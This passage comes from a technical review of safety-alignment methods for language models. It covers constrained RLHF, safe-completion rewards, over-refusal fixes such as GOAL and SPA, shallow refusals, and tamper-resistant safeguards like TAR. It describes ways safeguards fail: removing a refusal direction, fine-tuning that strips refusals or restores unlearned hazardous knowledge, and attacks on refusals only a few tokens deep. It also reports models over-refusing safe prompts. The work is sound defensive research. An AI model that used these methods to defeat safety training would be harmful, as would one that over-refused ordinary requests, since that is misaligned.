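However, constraining only the average of C is a weak safeguard. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give a refusal, with R = 0 and C = −1, or a harmful answer, with R = 2 and C = 3. With β = 1 and d = 0, the solution has λ ≈ 0.77 and gives the harmful answer 25% of the time, because three refusals offset each harmful answer in the average. Raising d to 0.8 reduces this to 5%.

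The experiments applied three rounds of the method to Alpaca-7B. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's, and also rated the final model as more helpful. Seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, all gave a worse balance of helpfulness and harmlessness than the adaptive multiplier. In the convex version of the problem, a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier would give the same solution, so the adaptive multiplier's advantage must come from finding a good weight or from changing it during training. None of these results measures over-refusal.

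Several successors address weaknesses in the constraint. Because an average can hide rare but severe harm, *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares whole distributions of harm scores. It aims for a model that is no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a guarantee, missing from the original method, that the trained model meets its limit with high probability.

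The multiplier can also cause convergence problems. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) warns that the usual updates may converge only when averaged over training steps, although developers deploy the last model. For example, if a model weight x descends on xλ while λ ascends on it, with a step size of 0.1, the pair (x, λ) moves from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1) and then (0.99, 0.2). It keeps circling the solution (0, 0) and slowly drifts outward. The paper modifies both updates to stop the circling and proves convergence for the last model. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead.

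### Rewards for safe and helpful answers

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that combines the two goals in each answer. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, define it as

reward = h × s

Here s is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the safety policy, 0 for a severe violation, and in between for milder ones. The helpfulness h also ranges from 0 to 1. An answer can get a high h by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering safe alternatives. A bare refusal gets a low h, which directly discourages over-refusal.

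Yuan and colleagues describe their aim as maximizing helpfulness within strict safety constraints, but multiplying helpfulness (h) by safety (s) doesn't enforce such constraints. An answer with h = 1 and s = 0.6 earns 0.6, more than the 0.5 for a fully compliant answer with h = 0.5 and s = 1. For a single answer, maximizing h × s is the same as maximizing log h + log s, which weights the two terms equally. A completely useless safe answer and a severe violation both earn 0.

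A controlled experiment compared this reward with refusal training on otherwise identical models, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The new reward improved safety on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and kept it about the same elsewhere. On malicious prompts, the helpfulness of safe answers rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. On a separate sample of 2,000 prompts, human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for refusal training. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

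GPT-5 was safer than o3, an earlier model with refusal training, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, though the two models differ in many other ways. Its unsafe answers were also less harmful. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled experiment, safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illicit activity, and Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor. A product reward would be expected to cause such failures, because it penalizes minor violations only lightly.

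*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) uses different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts. The reward for harmful prompts prioritizes safety. For harmless prompts, the reward takes the minimum of several scores, so a safe but useless answer can't score well. This removes much of the conflict between safety and helpfulness, provided the prompt labels are correct.

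In *SPA*, Huang, Wang and Zhang (2025) come closest to giving harmlessness true priority over helpfulness. They consider it infeasible to optimize a language model fully for harmlessness before turning to helpfulness, so they apply the priority to pairs of answers. The model writes several answers to a prompt, scores each for harmlessness and helpfulness, and then writes an improved one. In each training pair, the more harmless answer is preferred, and helpfulness only breaks ties.

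Two details weaken this priority. The method keeps a prompt only if the improved answer beats all the others on both harmlessness and helpfulness, so comparisons with that answer involve no conflict between the two. It also weights each pair by the difference in total score. If one answer scores 9 for harmlessness and 2 for helpfulness, and another scores 8 and 3, both total 11 and the pair gets no weight, even though a priority matters in such cases.

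On prompts from the Safe RLHF data, SPA raised the harmlessness of Llama 3.1 8B from 9.62 to 9.90 and its helpfulness from 5.23 to 7.14, as scored by GPT-4o. On the WildGuard safety dataset, SPA scored 8.85 for harmlessness and 6.22 for helpfulness, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning scored 9.79 and 3.20. A strict priority for harmlessness would favor supervised fine-tuning on WildGuard. Most developers would probably still choose SPA, which suggests that they want safety above some threshold and then as much helpfulness as possible. Huang and colleagues' definition of priority also requires only that a threshold be met.

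### GOAL

GOAL changes the training updates instead of the reward. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that the gradients for refusing different harmful prompts are very similar and lie mostly along a few directions. These gradients align better with the gradient for refusing a borderline prompt than with the gradient for helping with it, so learning to refuse harmful prompts also makes the model more likely to refuse borderline ones. In the two-weight example, this happens because every step on f raises b.

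The method first computes a gradient for each harmful training example and uses a singular value decomposition to find the ten strongest directions. During training, it removes these directions from the gradients of borderline prompts, which the model should answer helpfully. It leaves the gradients of harmful and ordinary prompts unchanged. A second loss, with a weight of 0.1, pushes the model's internal representations of harmful and borderline prompts apart.

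In the two-weight example, the harmful gradient points along (1, 1), and a helpful step on a borderline prompt lowers only b. Removing the (1, 1) component leaves a step that lowers b and raises w by the same amount. The model then moves from b = w = 2.3 towards b = −5 and w = 9.6 without changing its refusals of harmful prompts, which is the selection the bilevel problem requires. If w can't exceed 6, the model stops at b = −1.4.

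Gradients from harmful prompts pull borderline prompts towards refusal, and GOAL leaves those gradients unchanged. Its projection therefore doesn't prevent this pull, although Chen, Hao and colleagues say it does. In the example, the projection halves how much each helpful step lowers b. Its benefit is that the model still refuses harmful prompts after those steps. GOAL is therefore a weighted sum that gives refusal partial priority. It resembles BLUR, but it uses ten directions computed in advance, and ordinary prompts can still weaken refusals.

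All the methods that needed training used the same kind of data, which for GOAL was 200 harmful, 200 ordinary and 100 borderline prompts. The results for Llama 2 7B were:

| Method | Borderline prompts answered, OR-Bench-Hard | Borderline prompts answered, OKTest | Safe answers, JailbreakBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 26.5% | 76.0% | 96% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 92.3% | 96% |
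| SCANS | 40.5% | 97.7% | 94% |
| DCR | 73.0% | 92.0% | 94% |
| ACTOR | 74.9% | 93.3% | 95% |
| GOAL, projection only | 72.0% | 94.0% | 95% |
| GOAL, representation loss only | 69.0% | 93.7% | 96% |
| GOAL | 77.0% | 97.0% | 96% |

DCR, the method from *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, separates the two kinds of prompt before safety training, and SCANS adjusts the model's activations without retraining it. Across three models and five over-refusal tests, GOAL was best or tied for best in 13 of 15 cases. On OR-Bench-Hard, ordinary fine-tuning raised the score by 40 points and GOAL added another 11, so most of the gain came from the data. The training data included prompts from OR-Bench-Hard but not from OKTest. The original model was clearly far from any trade-off between safety and answering borderline prompts, because it could answer many more of them without becoming less safe on JailbreakBench.

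### The order of training

A weighted sum or a bilevel problem has the same solutions whichever data a developer uses first. Actual training doesn't. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, taught models to refuse both questions they couldn't answer and requests that were unsafe. They tried each order, and also mixed the data in a single run. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

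| Training | MMLU | GSM8K | Harmful prompts refused (AdvBench) | Unsafe prompts refused (XSTest) | Safe prompts refused (XSTest) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 62.9% | 65.5% | 21.4% | 100% | 26.4% |
| Knowledge only | 65.5% | 42.3% | 31.4% | 97% | 59.6% |
| Safety only | 57.4% | 50.3% | 64.8% | 100% | 12.4% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 61.8% | 66.6% | 69.4% | 100% | 15.2% |
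| Safety, then knowledge | 46.6% | 35.3% | 95.4% | 100% | 74.8% |
| Both together | 55.4% | 52.3% | 70.8% | 100% | 16.0% |

Teaching safety last preserved general ability and kept over-refusal low. The reverse order lowered the model's MMLU score by 15 points and made it refuse three quarters of safe prompts. Qwen and Gemma models showed the same pattern.

Both orders refuse all of XSTest's unsafe prompts, so on that benchmark this looks like pure selection. On AdvBench, however, the reverse order is much safer. A developer who ranked models only by refusals on AdvBench would choose the one that refuses most safe requests and fails most maths problems.

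Son and colleagues suggest that safety training suppresses answers broadly when knowledge training follows it. A simpler explanation for the over-refusal may be that the final stage has the most influence. In the single-stage results, knowledge training alone greatly increased refusals of safe prompts, while safety training alone reduced them because its data also train the model to avoid unnecessary refusals. The final stage's influence doesn't explain the loss of general ability, which was worse after both stages than after either alone.

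Timing also matters in pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Their safety data included harmful texts rewritten to explain the dangers, and conversations in which an assistant refuses. They introduced these data at the start, after 20% or 60% of training, or never. Before adding them, they trained the models only on safe text.

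With ordinary sampling, introducing safety data 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining produced the safest models, both before and after instruction tuning. Starting at 20% also preserved safety best after fine-tuning on mathematics. Before instruction tuning, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. Introducing safety data early slightly reduced over-refusal and didn't reduce general ability. Average accuracy was 37.2% when the data was introduced at the start, 36.7% at 20%, 35.6% at 60% and 36.1% without it.

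The best timing was different for SafeBeam, a way of generating text that discards continuations likely to be harmful. It relies on a marker that some training runs attached to harmful text, and it worked best when the marker was there from the start. Starting earlier also means more safety data, so these experiments don't completely isolate timing, although safety didn't rise steadily with the amount of data. All the models then went through the same instruction tuning, which included refusals, but they ended up with different levels of safety depending on the weights they had before it.

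### Shallow and deep refusals

Models with similar refusal losses can also differ in how they refuse. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. If something makes the answer begin differently, the model often continues as if it had never had safety training.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain this through the gradient. A model not yet trained to refuse seldom starts a refusal, but it can usually continue one. If it gives the first token of a 20-token refusal a probability of 0.01 and each later token 0.95, the first token contributes 4.6 to the loss and the other 19 together about 1.0. The slope of the loss, 1 − p as in the section on OFMU, is 0.99 for the first token and 0.05 for each of the others, so training mostly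 changes how answers begin.

Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this, assuming that the model becomes almost certain of later tokens. When they measured two Llama models on 256 harmful instructions, token probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but stayed well short of certainty, so the real effect is probably weaker than in the theorem. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes shallow refusals to a training signal that fades later in the answer.

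The usual refusal training data contain only responses that refuse from the first token, so the loss doesn't measure what a model does once it has started to comply with a harmful request. A shallow model, which refuses only in its first few tokens, and a deeper one, which can also recover later, can therefore both have a loss near zero. In bilevel terms, both are near-optimal solutions to the inner problem, and a test of over-refusal wouldn't distinguish them either. Gradient descent tends to find the shallow one because it is closer to the original model.

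*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) gives direct evidence that a low training loss can be misleading. It trains models to refuse while disturbing their internal activations in ways that encourage harmful answers. A variant trained without these disturbances reached the lowest loss, and did so fastest, but was much more vulnerable to them and did worse on StrongREJECT, a test of harmful answers. Its loss was lower partly because its training examples were easier. Among the other variants, the diversity of the disturbances mattered more than their number.

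*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) finds that when most refusals in the training data begin the same way, training changes the model's activations almost entirely along one direction. An attacker who can edit the model can then disable its refusals by removing that direction. More varied openings can spread the change over more directions and make the attack less effective, but they might also make GOAL's projection harder, since it relies on ten directions capturing most of the refusal gradient.

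Training on the same examples in a different order can produce deeper refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer a safe answer over an unsafe one relative to a reference model. Training moved in three stages from prompts where the untrained model's answer already resembled the safe one to harder cases. Compared with random order, this changed the model's behaviour beyond the first few tokens. Across three models with eight or nine billion parameters, harmful answers on unfamiliar tests fell by 13.6 percentage points and the success rate of five kinds of attack fell by 16.5 points, while over-refusal stayed near zero. The method also replaced the reference model after each stage, which changes the loss, so the order of the examples may account for only part of the gain.

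## TAR: safeguards meant to survive further fine-tuning

Anyone who downloads a model's published weights can keep training it, and even a little fine-tuning can remove refusals or restore unlearned knowledge. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), a method that searches for weights that stay safe after someone else fine-tunes them.

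The leader and follower in this bilevel problem are separate parties with opposed goals. The developer releases the weights, and an adversary then trains them further. The developer therefore controls only the upper level, whereas in the unlearning problems one developer controls both.

### The objective and the training loop

Write A(θ) for the weights that a simulated adversary reaches by fine-tuning θ on hazardous text. TAR minimizes

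c × (average of t(A(θ)) over simulated adversaries) + r(θ)

The tamper-resistance loss t is low if the model is still safe after the adversary's training. The retain loss r, which applies to the released model, combines the ordinary text loss with a penalty for changing the model's internal activations on harmless text. The weight c was 3 or 4 in the main experiments on hazardous knowledge.

Training starts from a model that already has an ordinary unlearning safeguard. The main loop then repeats three steps 750 times:

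1. Fine-tune a temporary copy of the model on hazardous text for 64 steps.
2. Compute the gradient of t at several points along that run.
3. Return to the original weights and update them with these gradients and the gradient of r.

The third step of TAR simplifies the gradient by treating any change in the starting point of the adversary's run as an equal change in its end point. The exact gradient would account for how the end point actually changes. Suppose a model has a single weight θ, and the adversary minimizes (θ − 3)² with a step size of 0.1. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 3. After ten steps, moving the starting point by 1 moves the end point by only 0.11, and after 64 steps by less than a millionth. In this example, the simplification greatly overstates how much the developer can influence the outcome.

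### Why TAR uses entropy

There are two problems with the obvious choice for t, which is the adversary's text loss with its sign flipped. Like gradient ascent, it has no lower bound. Tamirisa and colleagues also found that, even when they clamped it, the model learned to make the adversary's loss very high for the first few steps, but that loss then fell quickly and stayed low.

Averaging the adversary's loss over the run can hide this recovery. Losses of 40, 2, 2 and 2 at four points average 11.5, which looks better for the developer than a steady loss of 8, even though the adversary finishes with a loss of only 2.

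TAR therefore maximizes the entropy of the fine-tuned model's predictions. Entropy is at most about 11.8 with Llama 3's vocabulary, so one extreme point cannot dominate the average. The average reaches this maximum only if the model is completely uncertain at every point, in which case the adversary's loss is also about 11.8 throughout. In training, the entropy loss eventually kept the adversary's loss high for the whole 64-step run.

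For refusals, t is the DPO loss instead, which is low if the fine-tuned model still prefers refusing to giving a harmful answer.

### Results in 2024

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and the WMDP questions. The last column averages the results of up to 26 test adversaries. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Hazard | Model | Other subjects (MMLU) | WMDP, as released | WMDP, after fine-tuning |
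| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biosecurity | No safeguard | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Biosecurity | RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| Biosecurity | TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | No safeguard | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Chemical security | RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| Chemical security | TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | No safeguard | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
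| Cybersecurity | RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| Cybersecurity | TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

As released, the RMU and TAR models had similar WMDP scores. After fine-tuning, RMU had lost most of its effect, while the TAR model still scored close to chance. But TAR reduced accuracy on other subjects by 10.6 points on average. The developer controls this trade-off by choosing c. For biosecurity, raising c from 1 to 4 lowered WMDP accuracy after fine-tuning from 39.9% to 35.2%, and MMLU accuracy from 62.5% to 54.7%.

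The objective does not constrain what the released model knows before anyone fine-tunes it, so the model's safety at release depends on the initial safeguard. When Tamirisa and colleagues left out that safeguard, the model answered 47.3% of the biosecurity questions correctly as released, but only 35.5% after the adversaries had trained it.

Where TAR resisted the adversaries, their fine-tuning also damaged the model's general ability. Tamirisa and colleagues accept this because the adversary is then responsible for keeping the model useful. Harmless fine-tuning could still work. Training the biosecurity model on economics texts raised its economics accuracy from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. However, users have to keep hazardous material out of their data, or they may ruin the model.

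TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, the model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 6.3 out of 10 for conversational ability, down from 8.1.

Later evaluations found TAR and similar safeguards less reliable than the first results suggested. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) note in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* that the existing methods had no theoretical guarantees. According to *TamperBench* (2026), results in this field are hard to compare because studies use such different adversaries and metrics.

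### Why the problem is pessimistic

The developer cannot choose the adversary's reply, so there is no reason to make the optimistic formulation's assumption that the adversary will break ties in the developer's favour. *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2026) recommends the pessimistic formulation as the robust choice when the behaviour of the follower (here, the adversary) is unpredictable.

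The distinction remains in TAR because the developer's loss is not exactly the negative of the adversary's. If it were, all of the adversary's best replies would be equally bad for the developer. The adversary minimizes text loss on its own data, while the developer measures entropy on other data and ultimately cares about misuse. Models that fit the adversary's data equally well can still differ in how much other hazardous knowledge they recover.

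Sanyal, Ray and Mandal (2026), in *AntiDote*, state a worst-case problem directly:

minimize over θ the largest value of harm(A(θ)) over all A, subject to capability loss ≤ ε

Here A ranges over everything the adversary might do to the weights. The TAR paper deliberately places no limit on the adversary's budget, but this makes the problem trivial. An adversary with an unlimited budget could replace every weight, so the worst outcome would be the same whatever the developer released, and every model that met the capability limit would be a solution. The same happens if the lower level is an exact argmin over all weights, because the adversary's best model doesn't depend on where training starts.

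Limiting the adversary's training is therefore part of how the problem is defined, as well as a way to save compute. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude adversaries who could afford a significant fraction of the cost of pretraining, since they could train their own model without safeguards. But the best weights to release depend on the assumed budget, and nobody knows what a real adversary's budget will be. Even with a budget, a pessimistic problem can have no solution, as the Lucchetti example showed.

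### What simulated adversaries leave out

TAR replaces the adversary's best reply with the results of a few training runs of fixed length. The worst of these results is only a lower bound on the harm a real adversary could cause, because a real adversary may use other data or train differently. TAR also minimizes the average over simulated adversaries, which can look good even if some succeed completely, and a real adversary needs only one method that works. For example, an average accuracy of about 35% after fine-tuning could mean that 23 adversaries left the model at 30% and three restored it to 70%.

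One of TAR's ablations shows how much the choice of simulated adversaries matters. When Tamirisa and colleagues left one kind of adversary out of training, the model's biosecurity accuracy was 58.7% after that kind of adversary fine-tuned it. When they included that kind in training, the accuracy fell to 29.7%.

The length of the simulated run matters too. Suppose a model has two weights, u = 0.1 and v = 0, and its answer to a hazardous question is uv, which is initially 0. The correct answer is 1. If an adversary minimizes (uv − 1)² with a step size of 0.1, the answer is 0.09 after ten steps but 0.86 after twenty. A developer who simulated ten steps would think the model was safe. In TAR's experiments, longer simulated runs during training kept the adversary's loss high for longer at test time, but each extra step adds computation to training.

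*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) quantifies the effect of this mismatch on the developer's gradient. If the real adversary takes T steps and the simulated one takes S ≤ T, the relative error in the gradient is at most about

η [M₋T + M₊G(T − S)]

for a small enough step size η. M₋ and M₊ limit how fast the gradients of the adversary's and the developer's losses can change, and G limits how large the adversary's gradient can be relative to the developer's. An error below 1 means that a small enough step still improves safety after fine-tuning. With η = 0.001 and the three constants equal to 1, simulating 100 of 400 steps gives a bound of 0.7. Simulating all 400 reduces it only to 0.4, because the shortcut in TAR's third step still causes an error.

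The paper's method, PATCHER, makes long simulations practical by reusing each one for many training steps. It records how a simulated run changed the weights, then trains the model to remain safe when that same change is added. But the bound assumes that the real adversary uses the same data and step size as the simulated one, so it doesn't cover all possible attacks.

AntiDote avoids the shortcut by training a second network to produce harmful weight changes, which gives exact gradients through the simulated attack. Sanyal and colleagues warn that shortcuts like TAR's may underestimate the adversary. Their own network may also underestimate it, because it produces only low-rank changes and isn't guaranteed to find the most harmful ones.

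### Models that behave alike until someone trains them

In the two-weight example, changing u from 0.1 to 1 leaves the model's answer at 0, because v is still 0. But ten steps of the same fine-tuning now raise the answer to 0.98 instead of 0.09. Any loss computed only from the model's answers before fine-tuning is the same for both values of u. Rosati and colleagues show that the weights of large models can also be changed in a way that leaves the predictions almost unchanged but makes later training much harder. They also prove that an adversary with enough knowledge can undo such changes.

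Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether training a model to match one that never saw the unwanted data would be enough to make unlearning survive further fine-tuning. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the two models' outputs were nearly indistinguishable. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A randomly initialized model that had also learned to copy the oracle was about as slow as the oracle. An experiment with arithmetic gave the same pattern.

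Researchers usually judge unlearning by whether the model behaves like one retrained without the data to be forgotten. This standard is incomplete, because two models can both meet it and still differ in how easily someone can restore the knowledge. In a bilevel formulation, the two models can score equally on both the inner and outer objectives, so the training procedure determines which one results. Ordinary fine-tuning starts from a model that has the knowledge and tends to leave traces of it.

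Other recent work confirms that forgotten knowledge often returns. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) applied six unlearning methods to a six-billion-parameter model and found that brief further training often restored its original performance. With two methods, accuracy on the forget set returned to about 77%, close to the original 78.9%. They also found one case of seemingly permanent forgetting that left other abilities intact, but describe this as exceptionally hard to achieve. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that even fine-tuning on separate, harmless data can bring forgotten content back, so an ordinary user might restore it by accident.

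A model's training history also affects how it responds to later updates. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of the same model on the same four datasets in different orders, then applied identical unlearning to each copy. The copies diverged within a few steps, and forgetting was usually slowest when the unwanted data had come last. They prove that gradient ascent makes such differences grow exponentially in linear models. For example, if each step multiplies a difference by 1.2, a gap of 0.01 grows to about 2.4 in 30 steps. This evidence is less direct than that from the Korean experiment, because the copies may already have behaved somewhat differently before unlearning.

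Controlling where training starts is one way to choose among models that behave alike. Lee, Foote and colleagues first train a model to unlearn the unwanted ability, then damage a copy of it by shrinking the weights and adding random noise, and finally train the damaged copy to imitate the undamaged model. More damage makes the ability harder to relearn but takes more compute to repair. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and the method used 60–80% of the compute that retraining did.

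Another way is to keep the model from learning the material in the first place. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models pretrained on filtered data resisted more fine-tuning than earlier studies had tested. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used gradient ascent on some of the removed documents at regular intervals during pretraining. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and measured how much fine-tuning a model needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on medical texts. These are the results for models with about one billion parameters:

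| Method | Increase in loss on medical questions, before fine-tuning | Fine-tuning needed, relative to filtering alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering alone | 1.27 | 1.0× |
| Filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.5× |
| Filtering with gradient ascent during pretraining | 4.09 | 20.4× |

Before fine-tuning, the RMU model appeared to have the least medical knowledge, but it caught up with only about a fourteenth as much fine-tuning as the gradient ascent model needed. A developer who chose between the two by their loss on medical questions before fine-tuning would have released the less resistant one. Even the gradient ascent model caught up after fine-tuning on a tiny fraction of the data used in pretraining.
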